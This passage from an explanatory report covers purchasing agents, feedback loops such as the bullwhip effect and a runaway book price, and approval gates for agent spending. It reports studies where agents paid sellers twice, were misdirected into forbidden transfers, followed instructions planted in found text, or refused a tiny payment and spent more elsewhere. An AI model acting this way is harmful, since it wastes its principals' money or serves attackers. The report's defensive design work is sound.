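| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data source helped far more than changing the model, especially when the shared data was out of date. When a different model read the same data, 81.7% of unsafe proposals were still approved, compared with 7.3% when a different model used an independent source. If the marketplace wrongly lists 1,400 tyres, a second model will probably read 1,400 as well.

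Independent data also has drawbacks and limits. In the same study, a checker wrongly rejected 26.5% of sound actions when it read the independent source, compared with 12.1% when it read the shared data. When every source was degraded, a checker with both a different model and a different source still approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals. The benefit also disappeared in a test on financial tables, where a small model approved 20% of the wrong answers with the correct table and 17% with a corrupted one. A checker has to understand the data before a second source can help it, and the study doesn't show how larger models would do.

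Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. In 36 live trials, another program changed the data between the last check and the action, and every set-up that relied only on earlier checks let through the same twelve unsafe actions. The bicycle maker would face this problem if another buyer took the tyres after the maker's agent had confirmed the stock.

Using a mix of models offers a smaller and less certain benefit. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, which made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But on the general set of questions, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models. On the safety set, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models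 and another kind of automated judge. In the AI Village, agents from several developers all worked with the same invented contact list. A business also has to test and pay for each additional model, and retest it when its developer changes it.

A fixed calculation may add more variety than another language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a 21-agent system for building investment portfolios, warns that a shared model could turn the agents' apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and combining them with conventional optimization programs. For purchases, the rule that divides tyres by bicycles is a fixed calculation that can serve the same purpose.

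To discourage conformity, a company can have each agent record its answer before seeing the others', then have a rule or a person compare the answers. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists delaying the combination of answers among possible safeguards, along with preserving dissent and giving weight to where a claim came from. The company must pay for each agent to do the whole task, and giving each one access to the data it needs conflicts with keeping permissions narrow. Answering separately also doesn't prevent errors that come from a shared model or database, since each agent can make the same error on its own.

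If blind answers differ, a person can look into the order. Deciding how far to trust the answers is harder when they all agree. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) uses a mathematical model of nine agents voting yes or no. Each agent normally errs 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share faulty evidence and each errs 90% of the time. The majority is wrong in 11.75% of all cases, but in 24.28% of the cases where the vote is unanimous. If there is enough money to check about a quarter of cases, checking the close votes leaves an error rate of 9.98%, while choosing the checks that prevent the most errors, starting with the unanimous votes, leaves 6.73%.

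The result depends on how misleading the shared evidence is. If each agent errs in 80% of the faulty cases instead of 90%, checking the close votes first is best. In Kohli's measurements, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, more often than split ones, although nine independent judges would have been right almost every time they agreed. The bicycle maker doesn't know how misleading its agents' shared evidence is, so a person should check the orders on which the agents disagreed and a few of those that every agent approved.

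## How trade between agents can enlarge a small error

Checking each order separately can miss an error that grows from one order to the next. Suppose the bicycle maker's purchasing agent orders 100 tyres too many. The supplier's sales agent sees a busier factory and quotes a longer delivery time. The purchasing agent now needs more tyres in reserve to cover the wait, so it increases its next order, and the sales agent lengthens the delivery time again. After the first mistake, both agents read the figures correctly, but each responds to a number it helped produce.

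Two agents form a feedback loop when each one's actions change the price, stock or order that the other reads next. Each complete round of the loop multiplies a disturbance by a factor called the gain. If 100 extra tyres lead to 60 more in the next round, the gain is 0.6. The additions shrink (100, 60, 36 and so on) and never exceed 250 tyres in total. If 100 extra tyres lead to 120 more, the gain is 1.2, and after ten rounds the latest addition is about 620 tyres. Unlike the spreading number *R*, the gain measures how the size of an error changes, and an error can grow between just two agents.

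Feedback can also shrink an error. A higher price normally makes a buyer order less, which pushes the price back down. The gain is then negative, so the disturbance changes direction each round, and it dies out if the gain is between −1 and 0. If the buyer overreacts so much that the gain is below −1, orders swing back and forth by more each round.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

The best-known example involves two pricing programs with no language model. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how a researcher in his biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) dates Eisen's post to 22 April 2011.

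The two new copies belonged to the sellers profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheapest. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The loop's gain is the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a round.

Eisen's figures fit this rule closely. If profnath asked $1,730,045.91 on the first day, bordeebook's price should have been about $2,198,177. Two rounds later it should have been $3,536,674, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 by the end of the next day. After eight more rounds, the calculated price is within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak on 18 April. Rounding in the published factors probably explains the remaining difference.

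Each rule made some sense on its own. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. But the gain depends on both factors, and each seller had chosen only one. If bordeebook had also undercut its rival by 0.17%, the gain would have been 0.9966, and both prices would have fallen slowly until one seller set a minimum.

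Eisen points out that neither program had a "sanity check". On 19 April, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. If each round again multiplied the price by 1.268, bordeebook's would return to its peak in 51 rounds, or less than two months.

The prices spiraled without collusion, whereas the agents in Andon Labs' simulations agreed on prices. The spiral cost buyers nothing as long as nobody bought a copy, but a purchasing agent told to get the cheapest new one, with no spending limit, would have paid the inflated price.

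### Orders that swing more at every stage

A supply chain can enlarge a disturbance even when every company follows a reasonable rule. Chen, Drezner and colleagues report in *The Bullwhip Effect* that executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that customers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated even more. The executives named this growth in variability the bullwhip effect.

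Suppose a bicycle shop sells 100 tyres a week and waits two weeks for a delivery. It forecasts demand by averaging the last five weeks' sales, and each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including tyres on the way, up to two weeks of forecast demand. One week it sells 110 tyres. It then orders 114, which is 110 to replace those it sold and 4 more because its forecast for each of the two weeks has risen by 2. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the shop orders 96.

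Customers wanted 10 more tyres for a single week, and the shop ordered 14 extra. A distributor that applies the same rule to the shop's orders raises the increase to about 20, and a manufacturer that applies it to the distributor's orders raises it to about 27.

For a lead time of *L* periods and an average over *p* periods, each order equals (1 + *L*/*p*) times the latest demand, minus *L*/*p* times the demand from *p* periods earlier. If demand in each period is independent, the variance of the orders is therefore (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² times the variance of demand, which simplifies to

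1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

Variance measures how widely a quantity varies, based on its squared distances from the average. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is a lower bound if the shop also keeps a safety stock based on its past forecast errors.

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the variance of orders is at least 2.12 times that of demand. If each later stage has data only on the orders of the stage before it, the factors multiply, and after three stages the variance is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times that of demand. The typical swing in orders (the square root of the variance) is then about three times the swing in customers' purchases. If every stage has data on customers' actual purchases, the lead times add up instead, to *L* = 6, and the formula gives 6.28. Sharing the data therefore reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

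| Lead time per stage, periods averaged | One stage | Three stages, demand data not shared | Three stages, demand data shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 2, *p* = 5 | 2.12 | 9.5 | 6.28 |
| *L* = 1, *p* = 5 | 1.48 | 3.2 | 2.92 |
| *L* = 4, *p* = 5 | 3.88 | 58 | 17.32 |
| *L* = 2, *p* = 20 | 1.22 | 1.8 | 1.78 |

These figures assume that average demand stays constant, each period's demand is independent of the last, lead times are fixed, and every stage forecasts with a moving average and orders enough to bring stock up to a target. They also assume that a company can return surplus stock free of charge, since the rule sometimes produces a negative order. Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that this assumption matters little. Demand for bicycles is seasonal, which breaks the first assumption, so the table shows what makes swings larger or smaller but is not a forecast for the bicycle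 maker.

The swings come from updating the forecast. If the shop kept its target fixed, it would reorder exactly what it had sold and add no variability, but it would also run short every spring. The formula depends on the ratio *L*/*p*, which an agent could easily increase. Suppose an agent reviews sales daily instead of weekly, so that a two-week delivery takes 14 periods. If the agent averages the last five days, the variance of its daily orders is at least 22 times that of daily demand. If it averages 35 days, the minimum is 2.12 times again. An agent that follows the newest data closely may look more responsive while sending its suppliers more variable orders.

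So far, the disturbance only travels up the supply chain, because the supplier always delivers on time. A shortage creates a feedback loop between the supplier and the retailer. Chen and colleagues describe how a retailer that expects rationing inflates its order, because suppliers have tended to divide scarce goods according to order size. The supplier then mistakes the inflated order for real demand.

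### Language-model agents in the Beer Game

Researchers usually study the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how much beer to order from the next player up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Deliveries take about two weeks, and players pay for unsold stock and for orders they fill late. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents and ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model.

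Without any special preparation, agents running on GPT-5 mini had average costs 33% lower than those of student teams playing under the same conditions, and agents running on the small model Qwen-3 4B had average costs 77% lower. But costs varied a lot between identical games. The table gives the total cost for the whole chain and the spread, which is the standard deviation as a share of the average.

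| Agents | Average cost | Spread | Costliest of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Long and colleagues then compared the orders that Qwen agents placed in the same week of different games. The retailer's orders barely differed, but the differences grew at each stage towards the factory and as the weeks passed. The researchers call this "agent bullwhip". It persisted when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the differences came from the agents themselves. In the classic bullwhip effect, steady demand would produce steady orders.

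The researchers also asked the model for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders remained about as erratic. They concluded that the model was making systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to late orders and forgetting beer already on its way. Such errors are correlated, so a hundred answers from one model tend to repeat them.

A spending cap worked better. Long and colleagues limited agents' total spending to twice total customer demand, which stopped them from panic buying when stock ran out. This cut the spread for Qwen from 26% to 12% and the cost of the worst game by 45%. The effect on average cost is less certain, because the paper reports a saving of 22% in this comparison but only 3% in an earlier one. A company also has to choose the cap without knowing future demand, and a cap that is too tight would block a justified large order.

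Training produced the lowest costs when the researchers trained one shared model on the costs of all four roles, then let each agent act on its own local information. When they instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a problem for trade between companies, because the bicycle maker and its suppliers would naturally train their agents on their own costs, and few would want to share the figures that joint training requires.

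Sharing information also had mixed effects. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Telling them about stock levels and beer in transit helped little and often made the swings worse. People seem to respond differently. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing stock information reduced but didn't eliminate the bullwhip effect among human players. A report that a company's buyers find useful may therefore not steady its agents' orders.

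*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that agents in the Beer Game reproduced the bullwhip effect because they ordered short-sightedly, though they decided more consistently than people. It also finds that agents pursuing their own interests worsened the whole chain's performance. These findings don't contradict Long and colleagues, because agents can be steadier than people and still occasionally produce a game that costs more than twice the average, as GPT-5 mini did.

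Long and colleagues' main tests used small or older models, so a leading model might order more steadily. The game also leaves out most of what a real buyer could do about a strange order, such as cancelling it, finding another supplier or phoning someone.

### Two accidents with faster, simpler programs

Financial markets have used automatic trading for much longer than other businesses have used agents, and two accidents in those markets have detailed official records. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

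Earlier that afternoon, a mutual fund company had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Regulators valued the contracts at about $4.1 billion, according to *The Flash Crash*, a later article in the *Journal of Finance*. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The program took no account of price or time, according to the passages quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

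High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds, first bought some of these contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before, according to the regulators' figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This reselling raised the trading volume. Kyle points out in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the fund's program sold faster as a result, although the extra volume did not mean there were more real buyers.

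A rough calculation shows when such a loop keeps growing. Suppose other traders pass on each contract *m* times within a minute. One extra sale then adds 1 + *m* contracts to the volume, so the program sells 0.09 × (1 + *m*) more contracts in the next minute. Each extra sale leads to more than one further sale if *m* is above about ten.

The regulators' account has critics. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants did not believe the fund's sale caused the crash. Kyle argues that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash, though their selling made the fall worse. There is stronger evidence that feedback through trading volume sped up the selling than that it started the crash.

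The second accident involved a program that received too little feedback. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, through a fault in the software that sent its customers' share orders to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to one of eight servers, where a technician had failed to install new code. Orders on that server went to obsolete code that had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function years before and never retested the old code, so it no longer stopped.

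The server therefore kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's software registered that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the program sending them. The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Repeating the same mistake at high speed was enough to cause this, without the mistake growing from round to round.

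Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Staff then worsened the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

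### What carries over to business agents

None of these cases involved language-model agents from separate companies trading real goods, so they are relevant only to the extent that trade between such agents shares their causes. Knight's missing confirmation could easily recur. If a supplier confirms an order by email to an inbox that the purchasing agent can't read, the agent may conclude that the order failed and place it again. The harness can prevent this by checking for an open order for the same tyres before it sends a new one.

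A disturbance would grow more slowly here, because a language model usually needs seconds or minutes for a step and the bicycle maker places only about 40 tyre orders a year. Even with the booksellers' gain of 1.27 per order, a disturbance would take ten orders, or about three months, to grow elevenfold. Goods also have to be made, shipped and stored, so a full warehouse or a busy factory will eventually stop the growth. A contract that fixes the tyre price for the season removes the price from the feedback loop.

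But slow trading helps only if somebody is monitoring it. The booksellers' programs changed their prices about once a day, and Eisen watched the prices rise for more than a week before either seller stepped in.

A language model might also recognize that $1.7 million is an absurd price for a book about flies, which a program that only multiplies prices can't do. An agent that compares each price only with the previous one may still miss the problem, since a rise from $50 to $63 looks ordinary. Comparing the current price with the price six months earlier would reveal a spiral much sooner. Anthropic's shop agent didn't check what its metal cubes cost, so a company shouldn't rely on an agent to make these comparisons without being told to.

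A language-model agent can reconsider its price each round, whereas a fixed rule multiplies its rival's price by the same factor every day. In a pricing game in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), an agent with no sales history set a price of 70 in the first round to test demand. It sold nothing, while its rival sold 60 units at 40. An agent that reconsiders its price could drop out of a spiral that a fixed rule would continue. But such an agent can also start a disturbance, as the Qwen agents did even though customers bought four units every week.

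Agents that respond alike make a feedback loop stronger. Suppose one buyer's reaction to a supplier's quotes produces a gain of only 0.03, because the buyer accounts for a small part of the supplier's sales. If forty such buyers use agents that react the same way at the same time, the combined gain is 1.2. Each company could test its own agent and find nothing wrong. Similarly, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when financial markets are under stress, CNA reports. She added that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks, though this could change quickly.

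The bicycle maker can measure its own part of the gain before giving the agent more authority. It could replay old orders with the quoted delivery time 10% longer and see how much larger the orders become. Each case would need several runs because the agent's answers vary. The supplier's part is harder to measure. Unless the supplier agrees to a similar test, the bicycle maker can only check its records for signs that quoted delivery times tend to lengthen after its large orders.

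## How an approval gate for a purchase works

An order based on a misread forecast or inflated by a feedback loop costs little until the company commits to it, so just before that commitment is a good time for a check. An approval gate is a check outside the model that holds an action until a rule or a person allows it. With this gate in place, the bicycle maker's agent can still search, compare and bargain, but it has no login for placing orders or making payments. It submits a proposal, which separate software carries out only after approval.

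*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compared payment agents with and without an outside check in a simulated bank, using thousands of real attempts to misdirect their payments. Agents running on 14 models made 140 transfers to forbidden recipients in 76,842 runs without the check and none in 69,297 runs with it. The check achieved this while refusing only 187 of 25,640 transfer requests. Uchibeke's company develops such checks. The result also depends on correctly written rules. Confirming that a recipient is permitted doesn't establish that the company owes them money. The check let through 25,370 payments to permitted recipients, and the study didn't judge whether any of them had a good reason.

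### From proposal to record

The agent starts by filling in fixed fields, such as the supplier, bank account, item, quantity, unit, price, delivery date and purpose. If it sent prose instead, the software would have to interpret it and could miss a renewal clause. The gate should also read the facts from the order that will be sent. In *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a design for controlling agents' payments, the software reads the recipient and amount from the payment it is about to sign and ignores the agent's description. If it can't read the payment, it asks a person.

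Software then checks the agent's identity, the supplier, the category, the amount and the remaining budget. Without the identity check, any program that reaches the gate could spend the agent's budget. Without the supplier check, the agent could order the right tyres from a fraudster. Without the category check, an agent permitted to buy tyres could buy anything else at the same price. The amount check limits the loss from a single mistake, and the budget check limits the total loss.

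An approval gate has to use current spending limits. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of office agents, includes a supervisor's request to pay $86,400 for bearings. The first policy file the agent is likely to open lets the supervisor approve up to $100,000, but a later notice cut this to $50,000 four days before the request. The agent should therefore register the payment and leave approval to the finance manager. A gate avoids relying on an outdated limit if it holds a single current one and the company makes every change to it in the gate.

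Several permissions may apply to the same purchase. In Wang's design, one matching permission is enough, so a forgotten permission to spend €20,000 anywhere would override a limit of €2,000 per supplier. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design from the company ChainIT, requires a purchase to satisfy every limit. This is safer for the bicycle maker, but a limit nobody remembered to lift may block a good order. Neither paper measures how many bad purchases its design stops. For a future test, Wang proposes a target of blocking at least 90% of unauthorized transactions while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones.

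After the checks, the gate allows the proposal, refuses it or sends it to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies the refusal rules first, then the permission rules, and sends everything else to a person. If the gate could only allow or refuse proposals, the company would have to choose between losing good unusual purchases and accepting bad ones.

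An approval should cover only the exact transaction the person saw. Blackburn and colleagues' software computes a digest, a short code derived from every important field, and attaches the approval to that code. In their example, two people have to approve a $60,000 transfer to a long-standing supplier. If somebody changes the supplier's bank account after the first approval, the code changes and the approval process starts again. Without this link, the purchasing manager's approval of 1,200 tyres could release an order for 12,000.

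Approvals also need to expire, or a tyre purchase approved in March could go through in June at an outdated price. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, the system runs the checks again after a person approves, since the company may have blocked the supplier in the meantime. It then issues a permission to pay that lasts seconds to minutes and can be used only once. Signed mandates can carry similar terms from one company to another.

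The software must make each payment only once, which is difficult to ensure when the bank doesn't respond. The bank may have paid, or it may never have received the request, so an agent that tries again could pay twice. Blackburn and colleagues treat the result as unknown and have the software look up the first attempt by its reference number before sending anything else.

Some agents also pay twice because a seller asks them to. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets for buying data from simulated sellers. Sellers requested a second payment for the same data 108 times, and the agents paid 52 times. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Of the 175 failed runs, 55 failed mainly because the agent paid twice and another 55 mainly because it paid more than the listed price. A gate can catch both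 errors by comparing each payment with earlier receipts and each quote with the price list. However, refusing a payment can cost more than making it. In one task, Opus refused to pay a seller another $0.001 and bought the same document elsewhere for $0.010.

Finally, the gate records the proposal, the rules it applied, any approval and the result. Later checks for duplicates and remaining budget depend on this record. The record should also include what arrived. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated supplier charges for a full order and ships only part of it. An agent running on GPT-5.5 ordered at least 150 units each of three products from this supplier. An arrival notice listed 103 units of one product, but the agent never compared the warehouse stock with its orders.

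### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a purchase is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer catches a wrong purchase with probability *d*. *L* is the unrecoverable loss, the part of a bad purchase's cost that cancellation, refund or return can't restore. *c* is the cost of the review and the delay. Without a review, the company loses *p* · *L* on average. With one, it pays *c* and still loses *p* · (1 − *d*) · *L* on average through errors the reviewer misses. The review therefore pays when

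*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*

For example, with invented figures of 1% for *p*, 60% for *d* and $6 for *c*, the threshold is $6 / (0.01 × 0.6) = $1,000. A review is worth its cost if the unrecoverable loss exceeds that amount.

A business may lose much less than the purchase price on a mistaken order. If a supplier refunds 90% of the price of unused tyres, a mistaken $10,000 order puts $1,000 at risk. Tyres printed with the bicycle maker's name may be worthless to anyone else, so a $1,000 order for them puts the same amount at risk.

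The formula assumes that the reviewer never rejects a good purchase. If the reviewer rejects good purchases with probability *f*, and each such rejection costs *M*, the right-hand side becomes *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *M*. With *f* at 2% and *M* at $100, the threshold rises from $1,000 to about $1,330.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar rule, under which an agent should ask a person when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. They assume the person's answer is correct (*d* = 1). If an error would cost $1,000 and a review costs $6, the agent should then ask when its chance of error exceeds 0.6%. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the threshold rises to 1%, so fewer reviews are worthwhile. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers as becoming less reliable as requests pile up.

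The agent shouldn't decide when to ask for approval. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. Two models were about as likely to act as to ask when the accuracy was 54%, while others still tended to ask when it was above 90%. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations tested.

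Telling Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, the cost of an error raised its score for choosing correctly between acting and asking only from 62% to 64%. The score reached 79% when the model also reasoned at length. Training on worked calculations brought it close to 100%, but it fell to about 84% when the researchers stopped supplying the accuracy, *p*. So a model can learn to apply the rule, but the company still has to measure *p*.

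To estimate *p*, the bicycle maker can check a sample of past orders and count those it would have changed. It should do this separately for each kind of purchase, because agents' success rates can vary between kinds. In Chen and colleagues' test, agents succeeded in 94% of runs that mainly tested budgeting but in only 66% of those with dishonest sellers. Sonnet 5.5 passed every budgeting task but only 27% of the dishonest-seller tasks. The test ran each model only once per task, and the researchers' company sells access to models, so the bicycle maker would do better to rely on its own orders.

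The company can estimate *d* by putting known mistakes into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects. It can get a first estimate of *L* from records of past cancellations and returns, and should add the cost of running out of tyres. Nine minutes of work at $40 an hour puts *c* at $6, before any cost of delay. At that rate, the bicycle maker may decide to review all 40 of its yearly tyre orders for $240, but a company with 40,000 orders would pay $240,000.

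### Why the amount alone is a poor trigger

A single spending threshold treats every purchase of the same size as equally risky. The next table keeps the reviewer's 60% and the $6 cost but varies the error rate, again using invented numbers.

| Purchase | Chance of error | Review pays above an unrecoverable loss of |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat order from the usual supplier | 0.2% | $5,000 |
| Average purchase | 1% | $1,000 |
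| First order from a new supplier | 5% | $200 |
| Payment to changed bank details | 20% | $50 |

Practitioners name similar warning signs. Thoughtworks recommends extra verification for new suppliers, long-term contracts, sensitive data and unusual changes in purchasing patterns. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* mentions payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information. Blackburn and colleagues add irreversible payments. These lists rest on professional judgment, sometimes from people who sell payment controls, and none shows which warning sign catches the most errors.

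Changed bank details deserve attention even when the goods, price and supplier are all correct, because the whole payment may go to a criminal. An unusual quantity can be a tenfold error even when the total is below the limit. A three-year subscription at €80 a month commits the company to €2,880. If a supplier asks for customer data in return for a free service, the company can't take the data back once it has shared it.

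A purchase can also give an agent new abilities. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent with permission to spend $20 on a rented computer that can only read data. The payee, price and delivery receipt are in order, but the computer comes with an administrator's login. In another example, an agent may have one helper but signs up for four free ones, so no spending limit applies. A refund may return the money without cancelling the login. Zhu and Wang therefore add a second gate after delivery, so that the agent can't use a new login or service until software has checked what it permits.

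An approval gate can also take into account where an instruction came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example policy that treats instructions from the agent's principal differently from instructions in text the agent has found. If an instruction comes from found text, the policy forbids any irreversible action and refers even a request to read data to a person. The bicycle maker could apply this policy to a supplier's email that tells the agent to double its order, though the approval queue would get longer.

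A badly worded trigger can miss payments it was meant to catch. Wang's design can require a review of the first payment, but "first" means the agent's first under a given permission. If one permission covers four tyre suppliers, a payment to one would exempt the other three from this review. The company needs a separate permission for each supplier or a rule that checks each payee.

### Ten orders of $900

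Suppose a company reviews every order above $1,000 and its agent places ten orders of $900 each. The company has committed $9,000 without anyone reviewing the orders.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the orders would go wrong independently or together. Suppose each order has its own 1% chance of being wrong and none of the price can be recovered. With the illustration's figures, a review then saves $5.40 on average and costs $6, so the company is right to skip all ten. But the orders may all come from one misread forecast. In that case $9,000 is at risk, and a single $6 review of the whole plan would save $54 on average.

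A cumulative limit protects the company in the second case. The gate adds up each supplier's orders from the last 30 days that no person has reviewed, and requires approval if a new order would take the total above $1,000. The first $900 order goes through. The second would bring the total to $1,800, so a person reviews both. If the count restarts after each approval, the ten orders need five reviews, which cost $30, and never leave more than $900 unreviewed. Review would cost less if the agent proposed all ten orders together.

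An agent may split a purchase without bad intent, for example by ordering separately for each delivery date. People, however, sometimes seem to split purchases to avoid scrutiny. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examined Colombian public purchases, which cluster just below the value at which a stricter procedure applies. Purchases within 5% below that threshold were more likely to have a companion purchase from the same supplier, but only by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2.0%, so splitting explains little of the clustering.

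Contracts can also grow after approval. In Colombia, 48.9% of contracts just below the threshold later received an addition, compared with 44.1% of those just above it. An addition of more than a few percent takes a contract from just below the threshold to above it. The bicycle maker's gate should treat every change to an order as a new proposal and count its value together with that of the original order.

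The period over which a limit applies also matters. An agent with a calendar-month limit can spend the full amount on 31 March and again on 1 April, whereas a rolling 30-day limit counts both days together. Wang notes that a burst of orders could still use up a whole day's budget within seconds. Wang deducts each helper agent's spending from the budget of the agent above it, so that dividing the work among several agents doesn't increase the total.

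A warning before spending reaches the limit gives people time to react. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which covers employees' spending on AI models, gives an example rule that sends an email at 90% of the monthly limit and blocks further use at 100%. Its limits are on by default so that they apply even if someone forgets to switch them on.

Hard limits block good purchases as well as bad ones. In the *APEX* (2026) experiments, a spending policy reduced total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The paper counts the reduction as savings, though a business saves money from a blocked order only if it didn't need the goods.

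### Two orders and one remaining budget

A correct limit can still fail if two proposals arrive at the same time. *Provable Authority* describes an agent that may pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. With $5,000 of the monthly budget left, the agent submits two $4,000 proposals at once. If the software checks both before recording either, each appears to fit within the remaining budget, and the agent spends $8,000.

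The solution is to reserve the money during the check. The software handles one proposal at a time. It sets aside $4,000 for the first, which leaves $1,000, and then refuses the second because too little money remains. The check and the reservation have to be a single step, because otherwise the software could check the second proposal before reserving money for the first.

The company also needs a rule for releasing reserved money. In Wang's design, the software counts the money as spent once it has signed the payment, and releases it only if signing fails. It doesn't release the money when a confirmation fails to arrive, because the agent might still send the signed payment.

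Blackburn and colleagues reserve the money for a purchase before asking a person to approve it, so another order can't use the money while the request is pending. However, a forgotten request could tie up money needed for an urgent order. If the reservation expires with the approval request, the money becomes available again automatically.

### A policy for the bicycle maker

The bicycle maker could combine these rules in one policy. The values are examples, and if the rules give different results, the strictest applies. The €10,000 figure assumes that suppliers take back standard tyres for 90% of the price, which leaves €1,000 at risk. Purchases in the third column need approval from an authorised person.

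| Check | Agent may go ahead | A person decides | Gate refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The registered purchasing agent | – | Any other program |
| Origin of the request | Production plan or an employee | A supplier's message or a web page | – |
| Supplier | One of the four approved, with an earlier order completed | A new supplier, or an approved supplier's first order | A supplier the company has blocked |
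| Bank account | Matches the supplier record | Differs from the record | – |
| Goods | Tyres and inner tubes | Other bicycle parts | Anything else, including software |
| Order value | Up to €10,000, or €1,000 without a right of return | Up to €25,000 | Above €25,000 |
| Unreviewed orders from this supplier in 30 days, including this one | Up to €10,000 | Above €10,000 | – |
| Season budget after reservations | Covers the order | Order would use part of the last 10% | Doesn't cover the order |
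| Quantity | No more than the largest past order, and at most 2.5 per bicycle | Above either figure | – |
| Price | At most 10% above the last price paid | More than 10% above it | Quote has expired |
| Commitment | One delivery | Renewal, minimum purchase or exclusivity | – |
| Data the supplier receives | Order details | Designs or production plans | Customer data |
| Duplicates | No open order for the same need | A similar order is open | The agent has already used this quote |

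The table shows how the policy handles five purchases if tyres cost €12 and inner tubes cost €2.50. Each purchase passes the other checks unless the table lists a problem.

| Proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 200 inner tubes from supplier A, €500 | Allowed | Passes every check |
| 1,200 tyres from supplier A for 600 bicycles, €14,400 | Purchasing manager decides | Costs more than €10,000 |
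| 3,000 inner tubes from supplier C for 150 bicycles, €7,500 | Purchasing manager decides | Largest past order was 600, and this is 20 tubes per bicycle |
| 360 inner tubes from supplier B, €900, to a new bank account | Finance decides | Account differs from the supplier record |
| Forecasting software at €40 a month for two years, with access to customer data | Refused | Wrong category and forbidden data |

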